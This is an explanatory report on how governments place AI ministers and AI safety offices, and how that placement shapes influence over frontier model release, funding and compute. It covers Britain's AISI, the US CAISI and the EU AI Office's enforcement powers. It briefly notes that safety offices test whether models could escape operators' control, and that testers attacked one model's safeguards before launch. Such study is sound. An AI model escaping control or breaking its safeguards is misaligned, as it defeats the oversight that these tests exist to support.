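# Where governments place AI ministers and AI safety offices, and how placement affects their influence over frontier AI

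## AI ministers, safety offices and the centre of government

An AI minister is a politician whose named portfolio is artificial intelligence (AI), whatever their rank. A safety office is a government body that tests the most capable AI models or advises on their risks, whatever its official name. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which press reports in November 2026 referred to by a new name, CAISSI. Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

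Governments have put AI ministers and AI safety offices in different places, and sometimes they move them. When Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. Officials use the term "machinery of government change" for creating, abolishing or merging departments, or transferring functions between them.

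Opinions differed on whether the change would matter. Mark Boost, chief executive of the cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that an AI minister with cabinet authority would have "real leverage" over other departments. Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026) said that "what really matters is the clout and aptitude of ministers". Neither offered much evidence, and the two claims are hard to compare without knowing what a cabinet seat, a department or a reporting line gives its holder.

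### The centre and the departments

Political scientists use the terms "core executive" and "centre" for the head of government, the offices that serve him or her, and the bodies that settle disputes between departments. For Britain, *The centre of central government* (Blick and Jones, 2010) counts three institutions: the Prime Minister's Office at 10 Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. *The core executive and government* (Dunleavy, 2018) also includes the Cabinet, its committees and ministers. Under either definition, the centre consists of several institutions with different people in charge, so an office that moves into the Cabinet Office comes closer to the prime minister but gains no power over the Treasury.

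A line department is a ministry that runs one policy field, such as the US Department of Commerce. Line departments hold most of what a state needs to act: staff, budgets, and the powers that statutes give to particular ministers. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes in *Cabinet* that the prime minister sums up the cabinet's decisions but other ministers generally have to carry them out, because they hold the legal and financial powers. A decision made at the centre can therefore go unimplemented. For example, Heloise Dunlop of the same institute recalls in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the Government Digital Service struggled to carry out digital reform from the Cabinet Office.

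Some heads of government also appoint a coordinator, whom the press often calls a czar. The coordinator works at the centre of government and steers other departments without running a department dedicated to the task.

### Ranks of minister

The minister in charge of a British department is usually a secretary of state. The junior ministers are ministers of state and, below them, parliamentary under-secretaries. Ministers of state are politically senior, but according to the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*, the two grades are constitutionally similar because both carry out responsibilities delegated by the secretary of state.

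All secretaries of state are full members of the cabinet, the government's senior decision-making body. The prime minister also invites a few junior ministers to attend its meetings without being members. They can join the debate, but the secretary of state in their department remains formally responsible for decisions.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is one of these. Until 20 July 2026 he was an under-secretary in the science department. Burnham then appointed him jointly to the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Government Technology reported in *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, and asked him to attend cabinet. The Institute for Government lists him among five ministers who attend without full membership, and he addressed Parliament as a minister of state in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). *Who is Kanishka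 Narayan?*, in the Financial Express, wrongly called the post "a full cabinet role".

The chief secretary to the Treasury is on the same list and has the same kind of seat as Narayan, but she also oversees what departments spend. Any power she has over her colleagues comes from that oversight, and an AI minister does not gain similar power by having the same kind of seat.

Ministers settle much cabinet business without a meeting. A minister who wants a decision often writes to the members of a cabinet committee, a smaller group that handles one set of issues, to ask for their agreement, a process officials call a write-round. The prime minister picks the members, and the Institute for Government observes that the choice may reflect personal relationships as much as policy areas. Committee membership may therefore matter more than attending the weekly cabinet in determining whether an AI minister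 sees a proposal on data centres before colleagues settle it.

Joint appointments can also make a minister's job harder. Damian Green, who was a junior minister in the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice at the same time, described trying "to work to two bosses who may well have two different agendas". Dunlop has a related worry about Narayan, whose responsibilities are split between two departments when he might have had one united department behind him. Others have liked holding two posts. Jo Swinson, who covered equalities policy from two departments, said that it helped to prevent a "silo mentality".

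Other countries have similar layers under other names. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Are all government ministers members of the Cabinet?*, Australia's "outer ministers" have their own portfolios but attend Cabinet only when invited, and its junior ministers help Cabinet ministers with part of their work.

### Housing, reporting line, legal power and money

Placement means the department or central body that houses an office, or the department or departments in which a minister holds office. Three other things are separate from placement, though people often talk as if placement determined them.

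AI offices and officials differ in whom they answer to, what the law lets them do, and who pays for them and can stop paying. The reporting line, meaning the person they answer to, often runs to somebody in the host department, but it need not. For frontier AI, the most important power is release power, the legal authority to delay, restrict or forbid the release of a model.

A hypothetical country has a Model Testing Office in its industry ministry. The office's director reports to the prime minister's security adviser, and the defence ministry funds most of its work. A statute lets the office demand test results from developers but not stop a launch. If the prime minister moved the office into her own department, the director would still report to the same adviser, the defence minister could still cut the budget, and the office still could not stop a launch. If parliament instead amended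 the statute to let the office block launches, its power over developers would increase immediately, even if it stayed in the industry ministry.

Real offices can also sit in one part of government and report to another. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency inside the Department of Commerce. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre remained a division of Commerce and was allocated $10 million a year. Some critics feared that under this arrangement the executive branch might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others hoped that closeness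 to the president would bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

An official can have a reporting line that the organisation chart does not show. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit beside the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Funding can also cross departmental lines. In a statement from the Cabinet Office, Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, money that was part of the Defence Investment Plan.

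### Who decides on release, funding and compute

Developers normally decide when to release a model. Safety offices test models, often before launch and often with some safeguards removed. The tests show how far a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether it might escape its operators' control, and how easily users could break its protections. The testers share their findings with the developer and with other officials, who may or may not act on them.

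British ministers limited the AI Safety Institute's role in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for release decisions, and its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. It would also depend on developers for access to their models.

The American arrangement is voluntary as well. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations and lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements with developers. A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a framework through which developers could choose to give the government access to certain models for up to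 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Pre-release access, or permission to test a model before its release, is much weaker than power over the release itself, because a developer can decline to give it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that NIST's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not include all frontier companies.

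There has been one exception to the rule that the developer decides on release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. The Department of Commerce later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The authority came from export-control law. CAISI is in the same department but has only its voluntary agreements, so an office can belong to a department with power over release without having that power itself.

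Finance ministries and legislatures control public funding, which includes the safety office's own budget and the state's wider spending on AI, such as research grants, investment funds and public supercomputers. In 2023 British ministers promised to fund AISI at its predecessor taskforce's 2024/25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. American officials must carry out Executive Order 14409 "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means money that Congress has voted. A president can give an office new tasks by order but needs Congress to fund the work.

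Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Companies buy most of it, but governments affect the supply through planning permission, grid connections, energy policy and export licences for chips, which industry, energy and trade departments normally handle. The British science department set up AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres would get special approval processes and access to power. OpenAI still pulled out of one of the first big projects, a campus planned with the cloud provider Nscale, and cited regulation and high energy costs, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan disputed that British rules and prices were prohibitive. Even if he was right, an AI minister who wants more data centres has to persuade the colleagues who control permits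 and electricity.

Safety offices also need compute for their own work. In 2023 ministers promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. A large share of that compute would suggest that AISI can win resources for itself, but it would be poor evidence that AISI shapes national policy on compute.

### What counts as influence

An office's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a developer delays a launch by two weeks after a government test finds a flaw. If the developer's own staff had also found the flaw and would have delayed the launch just as long, the office had no influence on the date. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the office, so every claim of influence depends on an estimate, and these estimates vary widely in quality.

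The effect of placement is the difference between what an office achieved where it sits and what it would have achieved elsewhere with the same legal powers, money, staff and head of government. An office can have a great deal of influence that does not come from its placement. For instance, one with excellent engineers may get access to models wherever it is housed.

Four kinds of trace can show influence on the three decisions.

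| Trace | Decision | What would make it good evidence | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed launch date | Release | The developer had fixed an earlier date and ties the delay to a government test | Commercial timing, or the developer's own tests |
| A fixed safeguard | Release | The office reported a specific flaw and the developer closed it afterwards | Company staff or a private tester had already found the flaw |
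| A budget line | Funding | Drafts from before and after the office made its case contain different sums | The finance ministry or the head of government had already decided |
| A chip allocation | Compute | Records show the office's request, the rival claims and the reason for the choice | Spare capacity, or a plan that another department already had |

The most common mistake in judging influence is to count activity. Anthropic stated that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. This work may have improved the model, but the number of hours is not evidence that it did. The same applies to NIST's 40 evaluations and to meetings, since a minister can attend cabinet every week without changing anything.

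The effect of placement is harder to separate from what the head of government wanted anyway. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, told an audience that the public was right to expect the government to take AI's risks seriously, and that this was why the prime minister had brought him into cabinet meetings. If that is accurate, the prime minister was already concerned about AI before he gave Narayan the seat. The same concern could also lead him to back a new law or a larger budget, and the seat would then look effective even if it had made no difference. Better evidence comes from cases in which only placement or the head of government's priorities change, as when a new head of government with other priorities inherits the office where it is, or when an office moves while the head of government's interest in AI stays about the same.

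The British change of July 2026 is a difficult case in this respect because the prime minister, the minister's rank and AISI's host department all changed within days. Dunlop estimates that restructuring departments could also cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. If AISI had a poor first year in the Cabinet Office, the cause might be the disruption of the move rather than the new location.

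Influence can also leave no record. A developer that expects a government test may fix a weakness before the testers arrive, and an adviser may talk a minister out of a bad idea in an unrecorded conversation. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence that an office did nothing, especially if it works privately with companies and ministers.

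## Theories of why placement should matter

Political scientists have four arguments for expecting placement to matter, which concern access to the head of government, the resources that ministers and officials trade with each other, the delegation of decisions to allies, and the protection of an office from later governments. Scholars developed these arguments for legislatures, local referendums, American agencies and the British cabinet, so each needs some adapting to apply to an AI safety office. The arguments also favor different placements. For example, an office close to the prime minister probably has the best access, but the next prime minister can easily abolish it.

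### Access and the agenda

A head of government can attend to only a few of the questions officials might bring her. Gailmard (2023) argues that American presidents have to delegate because nobody could oversee everything the executive branch does. The political appointees who run the departments may then leave expert officials out of policymaking, which deprives the president's policies of their expertise. Gailmard doubts that a president can fix this by appointing and removing people.

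A safety office inside an industry ministry may be able to reach the head of government only through a secretary. If the secretary thinks the office's findings are unimportant, the head of government may never see them. According to the access argument, a direct route to the head of government would give the office influence that it lacks in the ministry.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how much someone gains by controlling proposals. In its main case, a local referendum on spending, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a fallback, usually set by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. Romer and Rosenthal assume that this official, whom they call the agenda setter, wants as much spending as possible and knows what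 the voters want, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

A proposer can get more when the fallback is worse. For example, when a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, voters approve a more expensive new one if the old one is in worse condition.

The same reasoning applies with a head of government in place of the voters. Suppose a government can decide how many weeks of testing a frontier model must undergo before release, a power neither the British nor the American government has under its present voluntary arrangements. The status quo is 0 weeks. The head of government wants 6, the industry secretary wants 2 and the safety office wants 10. Each prefers a number closer to their own favourite, and the head of government can only accept or reject what somebody else proposes.

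The head will accept anything from 0 to 12 weeks, because every number in that range is at least as close to her preferred 6 as 0 is. If the secretary controls proposals, he proposes 2 weeks and the head accepts. If the office can propose directly, it proposes 10 and the head accepts. Letting the office propose directly therefore adds eight weeks of testing, although the head's wishes and powers are the same in both cases.

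Now suppose that the head wants only 1 week. She will accept at most 2 weeks. At 2 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. The secretary proposes 2 because he wants 2, and the office proposes 2 because it can get no more, so direct access gains the office nothing.

Being able to amend proposals changes the outcome, but it doesn't always help the head. A head who wants 6 weeks of testing will change any proposal to 6. The office still submits one, since it prefers 6 to 0. The secretary keeps the question off her desk, which political scientists call gatekeeping, because 6 is four weeks from his favourite and 0 is only two weeks from it. Testing then stays at 0, which is further from what the head wants than the outcome when she could not amend. To get 6 whether the office or the secretary controls proposals, she would have to be able to start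 one herself.

A legal minimum of 4 weeks works differently because it replaces 0 as the fallback. A head who wants 6 weeks will now accept only 4 to 8. If the secretary makes the proposal, testing stays at the 4-week minimum, while the office can get 8 weeks if it proposes, two fewer than without the law. In Romer and Rosenthal's paradox, a better fallback weakens whoever controls the agenda because the person deciding loses less by refusing.

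| Rule | Head wants 6, secretary proposes | Head wants 6, office proposes | Head wants 1, either proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, no minimum | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Head may amend, no minimum | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Accept or reject, minimum of 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Head may amend, minimum of 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

For a head who wants 6, each change narrows the gap between the two routes, and together they cut it from eight weeks to two. For a head who wants 1, the route never matters, but the law adds two or three weeks. There is some evidence from Oregon for the effect of the fallback. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that a guaranteed minimum budget sharply limited what school officials could get by threatening voters with little or no money.

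The main weakness of the model is that the head hears only one proposal and cannot ask anyone else for another. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A real prime minister can consult the finance minister or a security adviser, and she can also decide who makes proposals. *The Three A's of Government Formation*, by Dewan and Hortala-Vallve, models a prime minister who sets both the jurisdictions of departments and the type of proposal each minister can make. If she wanted 6 weeks and suspected her industry secretary of holding the question back, she could give it to somebody else. The safety office's new access would then result from her wishes, as Narayan's seat at cabinet may have resulted from Burnham's.

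Other assumptions make the agenda setter stronger. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the setter makes a series of proposals to a group of voters, each building on the last vote. Under a condition that holds in many settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was. The result depends on finding a majority for each step. It may therefore fit a cabinet committee better than a prime minister who decides alone, because in a committee a minister can look for different allies at each stage.

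### What ministers and officials have to trade

Scholars of British government long argued over whether the prime minister or the cabinet was in charge. Rhodes (1995), in *From Prime Ministerial Power to Core Executive*, drew on earlier work with Patrick Dunleavy and helped shift attention to who depends on whom, and for what.

The premise is that nobody in government has everything they need to act alone. *Core Executive Politics in the Cameron Era, 2010–16* describes policymaking on this view as negotiation between people who need each other's help, which looks little like a chain of command. The prime minister depends on the cabinet and the departments, but she also has powers to bargain with. *The Core Executive*, a set of lecture slides on British politics, lists her powers to hand out government jobs, dismiss ministers and restructure departments.

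A safety office also has things to trade, such as its engineers, test results and working relationships with developers. A security adviser who wants early warning of a model that can help with cyberattacks might offer the office time with the prime minister in return. But an energy minister deciding which data centre gets a grid connection may want nothing the office has, in which case moving the office to the centre of government would add little to its influence over compute.

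An office that moves can also lose the help of the people it used to work beside. The Government Digital Service, which had trouble carrying out reform from the Cabinet Office, fits this argument well. It had the authority of the centre, but departments ran the services it wanted to change.

Resource dependence is hard to test because it can explain almost any result afterwards. An office's success or failure can be put down to how much it had that others needed. A fair test would require listing each side's resources before the decision. Rhodes observed in 1995 that, with a few exceptions, scholars had published hardly any systematic fieldwork on the prime minister or cabinet.

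The argument may also understate the head of government's power. Prime ministers who can break up a department, as Burnham did, can move resources from one minister to another. They still need other people to run whatever they create, but they have more control than those people over the terms on which the two sides exchange resources.

### Allies and information

Theories of delegation start with a boss who knows less than her subordinate. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) explains that an expert subordinate can choose a policy that suits the circumstances better than the boss could. But the subordinate may have different goals. A common conclusion, in models by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran among others, is the "ally principle", which the survey *Theories of Delegation* defines as delegating to agents with similar goals.

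When the safety office's goals differ from those of the head of government, she loses information as well as control. Suppose that, by her own standards, half of new models need 2 weeks of testing and half need 10, but only the office can tell which are which. Without its help, she might choose 6 weeks for every model, which is 4 weeks too long for half of them and 4 weeks too short for the rest.

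Suppose next that the office always wants 3 weeks more than she does. It wants 5 weeks for a fairly safe model. If it tells the truth, she will choose 2, and if it raises a false alarm, she will choose 10. Since 2 is closer to 5 than 10 is, the office tells the truth, and she gets the right answer both times.

An office that wants 5 weeks more than she does calls every model dangerous. It wants 7 weeks for the fairly safe model, which is closer to the 10 she would choose for a dangerous model than to the 2 she would choose for a fairly safe one. She therefore learns nothing from its reports and goes back to 6 weeks. Letting the office decide would be worse, because its choice would be off by 5 weeks instead of 4.

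Placement affects whom an office reports to. An office that wants a lot of testing may disagree strongly with an industry secretary but largely agree with a prime minister. It would then have a reason to exaggerate the risks to the secretary and to be honest with the prime minister, so moving it under the prime minister could improve the government's information even if nobody changed their mind. The office can also reduce the problem by showing its evidence, because a recording of testers breaking a safeguard is harder to exaggerate than an opinion about risk.

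A seat at cabinet meetings may also help by spreading information. *Information Aggregation and Optimal Structure of the Executive*, by Dewan, Galeotti and colleagues, models governments in which politicians hold private information. In the model, a government does better when ministers share information with all decision-makers in cabinet meetings than when they talk privately. On this account, an AI minister's attendance is useful because the energy and finance ministers hear the same facts as the prime minister. The benefit would be small if ministers had already settled the matter by letter.

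The ally principle is fragile. Politicians usually delegate to institutions whose members hold different views, and *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* finds that adding a hierarchy to the model is enough to undercut the principle. A prime minister can appoint an AI minister who agrees with her and still get advice from officials who do not. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find conditions under which the boss would rather appoint an amateur than an expert.

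*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) traces many results in this literature to a little-examined assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the government chooses. That seems wrong for frontier AI, because officials are probably less sure what will follow from a launch with no testing than from one after ten weeks of testing. The ally principle, which holds that bosses listen more to people who share their goals, looks plausible to most readers, but the models support it less strongly than the word "principle" suggests.

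### Making an office outlast its government

Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that American political appointees hand more power to civil servants who agree with them, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory on a similar worry about losing power. Groups that win power know that they may lose it and that their opponents could then dismantle what they created, so they try to insulate their creations from politics while they can.

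de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, lists the devices that Moe had in mind. The winners can write detailed rules into law, staff the agency with professionals who will defend their autonomy, limit political oversight, give the courts a larger role, and put the agency in a friendly part of the government. The last of these is a choice of placement. People who trust the scientists in a standards agency more than they trust the next president have a reason to leave a safety office there, even if it gets less attention.

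Insulation also constrains the people who create it. Moe wrote that political uncertainty leads the winning group to favour "structural designs it would never favor on technical grounds alone".

In the United States, Congress has often insulated agencies from the president in particular. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) describes how different devices weaken different presidential powers. Fixed terms make it harder for a president to remove an agency's leaders, and rules on party balance limit whom he can appoint. Some agencies bypass the White House's review of their budgets. Others are outside the president's authority to reorganise the government, so he cannot simply move them. In 1938 Harry Truman, then a senator, wanted an independent commission rather than a cabinet department to regulate waterways, saying, "Transportation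 should be no political football."

Lewis raises an objection to the theory. Politicians insulate agencies because they fear losing an election, but a new majority could repeal the law that insulates them. He answers that the new majority often has no strong reason to do so. Abolishing an agency is difficult, and Congress will usually tolerate one whose policies it finds acceptable. An agency that the president cannot easily control tends to stay closer to the views of the middle member of Congress, so Congress has less reason to abolish it. Lewis found that insulated American agencies do last longer than others.

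This answer works less well in Britain. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that a law gives little lasting protection in a parliamentary system, because a government with a majority can change it. According to Lewis, they expected politicians in such systems to deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who receive them. A British safety office might get more protection from researchers, companies and foreign governments that rely on its work than from an Act of Parliament. An Act would still give some protection, because a government would have to defend its repeal in Parliament.

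De Figueiredo objects instead that Moe treats electoral uncertainty as if it were always the same. In his model, two parties that expect to take turns in power can tacitly agree to leave each other's agencies alone, and greater uncertainty makes this easier. When one party nearly always wins, only the weaker one insulates its programmes. An AI office that both main parties valued might survive with no special protection. Lavertu (2013), in *Issue-Specific Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation in US Federal Agencies*, notes that existing models of insulation have conflicting implications, so an agency's long survival does not show which is right. Survival may not show influence either, since an office can last for years with very little to do.

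### Being heard and being believed

Heads of government tend to listen to people they see often and whose aims they share, so an office close to them is more likely to be heard. But that closeness can also make outsiders trust the office less. When it says that a model is safe, foreign governments, independent researchers and the public want to know whether it would have said so anyway to please the prime minister.

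Lupia (1992) studied a similar problem in referendums, where voters are unsure what a proposal's sponsor wants and can look to credible endorsements. An endorsement is useful only if the endorser would have refused to endorse a bad proposal.

Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that an independent office approves 90% of the safe ones and mistakenly approves 10% of the dangerous ones. Someone who hears of an approval can be 90% confident that the model is safe. If a prime minister who wants quick launches pressures the office into approving 60% of dangerous models, an approval justifies only 60% confidence. Even if nobody has ever pressured the office, an outsider who thinks there is an even chance that it is under pressure should be only 72% confident.

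Critics of CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office worried about its independence. But independence can also reduce an office's influence. If an office can publish findings that embarrass the prime minister, her staff may keep it out of early conversations, when advice is most useful.

People often overstate this trade-off by treating distance from the head of government as independence. An office in an industry ministry can come under pressure from a secretary who wants investment from the companies the office tests. Outsiders care whether anyone can change or suppress a finding, and a law could forbid that even if the office's director briefed the prime minister every week. Some developers might be more willing to share a model with an office close to the prime minister, so closeness could help the office get access before release while making the public trust its published results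 less.

### Predictions

The theories lead to five predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. If access matters, an office that gains a direct route to the head of government will win more disputes with its old department when the head leans towards the office's view. It will win few more when she agrees with the department.
2. If resources matter more, moving an office to the centre will change decisions on public funding and compute only when money, staff or legal powers move with it.
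3. Moving an office closer to a head who shares its aims will bring it more work, and outsiders will put less trust in its findings even if its methods stay the same.
4. A basis in statute will help an American office to survive a change of president. It will make less difference to a British office when a new government has a secure majority.
5. If placement has no effect of its own, offices with similar legal powers, money and staff, under heads with similar aims, will get similar results wherever they are. A move that changes none of these will leave launch dates, budgets and chip allocations as they were. The testing model gives this result when the head wants only 1 week. For launch dates, it is also a reasonable expectation as long as developers can refuse to let the government test a model at all.

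## Formal powers and reporting lines across countries

To test whether placement matters, we need to compare offices that are in different parts of government but have similar powers and money. We can identify them by looking at what powers the law gives each office and whom its staff answer to. The British, American and EU rows below describe late 2026. The other rows describe the start of 2026, and some ministers may have changed since.

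| Country | AI minister and rank | Safety office | Host body | Reporting line | Release power | Money and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Minister of state who attends cabinet | AISI | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office; its vice-chair also advises the AI Taskforce beside the prime minister | None | No say over other departments' budgets; ministers promised it priority on public supercomputers |
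| United States | None | CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce, and informally a White House office | None for CAISI; Commerce has used export controls on models | $10 million a year; Congress votes the money |
| European Union | None by title; an executive vice-president covers AI | AI Office | DG CONNECT, a Commission directorate-general | DG CONNECT and the executive vice-president | Yes, through Commission decisions | An EU digital programme pays its costs; it coordinates AI strategy |
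| China | None | Cyberspace Administration registers services; a network of institutes studies safety | Communist Party centre and the state, under two names | Party leadership | Yes, for services offered to the public | Mostly planning, industry and science ministries |
| Japan | Minister of state for AI strategy, with other portfolios | Japan AI Safety Institute | A public agency under the industry ministry | The agency, with several ministries steering | None | Ministries hold the budgets; a headquarters under the prime minister coordinates |
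| South Korea | None by title; the science minister, a deputy prime minister, covers AI | Korean AI Safety Institute | A state-funded research institute | Science ministry | None for the institute; the ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Mostly the science ministry |
| Canada | Full cabinet minister without a department of his own | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Industry department | None | Industry department runs the main compute programme |
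| United Arab Emirates | Minister of state in the federal cabinet | No dedicated office for testing frontier models | AI minister works from the prime minister's side of government | Prime minister | None | Abu Dhabi's own council and investment companies are central |
| France | Junior minister attached to the economy ministry | INESIA, a network of existing bodies | No separate legal body | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | None; EU law reserves the power to the Commission | Economy ministry and the prime minister's investment secretariat |

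### An enforcement office inside a directorate-general

The EU's AI Office enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), one of the ministry-like departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

In June 2023, the European Parliament's negotiating position called for a more independent office, set up as a separate EU body with its own legal personality, according to Holistic AI's *European Artificial Intelligence Office Established*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) instead put the Office inside DG CONNECT and made it subject to the directorate-general's annual management plan. DG CONNECT had to supply the officials from its own staff. The Digital Europe Programme,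 an EU spending programme, pays for outside staff and operations. Kroet (2024) reported that the new Office was a restructuring of an existing AI unit, whose director, Lucilla Sioli, stayed in charge.

The Office also has no legal existence apart from the Commission, and the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office (Future of Life Institute, *Article 88*). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the Office as able to issue fines, but this is shorthand. Office staff investigate and help prepare decisions, which the Commission then adopts. If Sioli wanted a model taken off the market, she would presumably have to convince her superiors in DG CONNECT and Henna Virkkunen, the executive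 vice-president for technology.

The founding decision also gives the Office the job of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and helping the EU's economy compete. Sioli's remit, according to IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, covers the EU's AI strategy and research coordination as well as the AI Act. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and many of the others work on regulation. Officials who judge whether to restrict a model work in the same office as colleagues whose job is to get more AI into European companies.

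The Office has less say over compute than over compliance. Under its founding decision, it is meant to cooperate with the EU's supercomputing body but has no control over that body's machines. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has presented the larger plans herself. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, she said that seven "AI gigafactories" were planned and that Europe was mobilising about €30 billion for them. She had also appointed a special envoy for industrial AI.

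### From an information request to a fine

The rules cover developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against intruders and report serious incidents.

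These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Several groups can prompt the Commission to act. National authorities can ask it to use its powers, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer. The AI Office also has a scientific panel, with 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model, after which the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

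Before using its formal powers, the Office usually talks to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves those powers for when talking is not enough.

The formal procedure usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents a developer must keep by law, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

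The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the Office test the model itself when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers tried. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for this kind of access.

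*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but a withdrawal request requires no evaluation and needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

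The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine if a developer ignores a request for these measures, so they are not voluntary. A developer can also be fined for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly or refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, it must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

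Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can see the evidence against it and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

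This procedure could take much longer than the few weeks in which a developer decides whether to launch, so Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation matters most for release. It lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds prima facie (at first sight of the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act.

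This is full power over a model's release, but it may be open to legal challenge. The Act requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a developer could argue that an emergency ban goes beyond both. The rules also apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that its developer has not yet offered there. The Commission might then rely on an earlier breach, such as a failure to notify it of a large training run, but no case has tested this.

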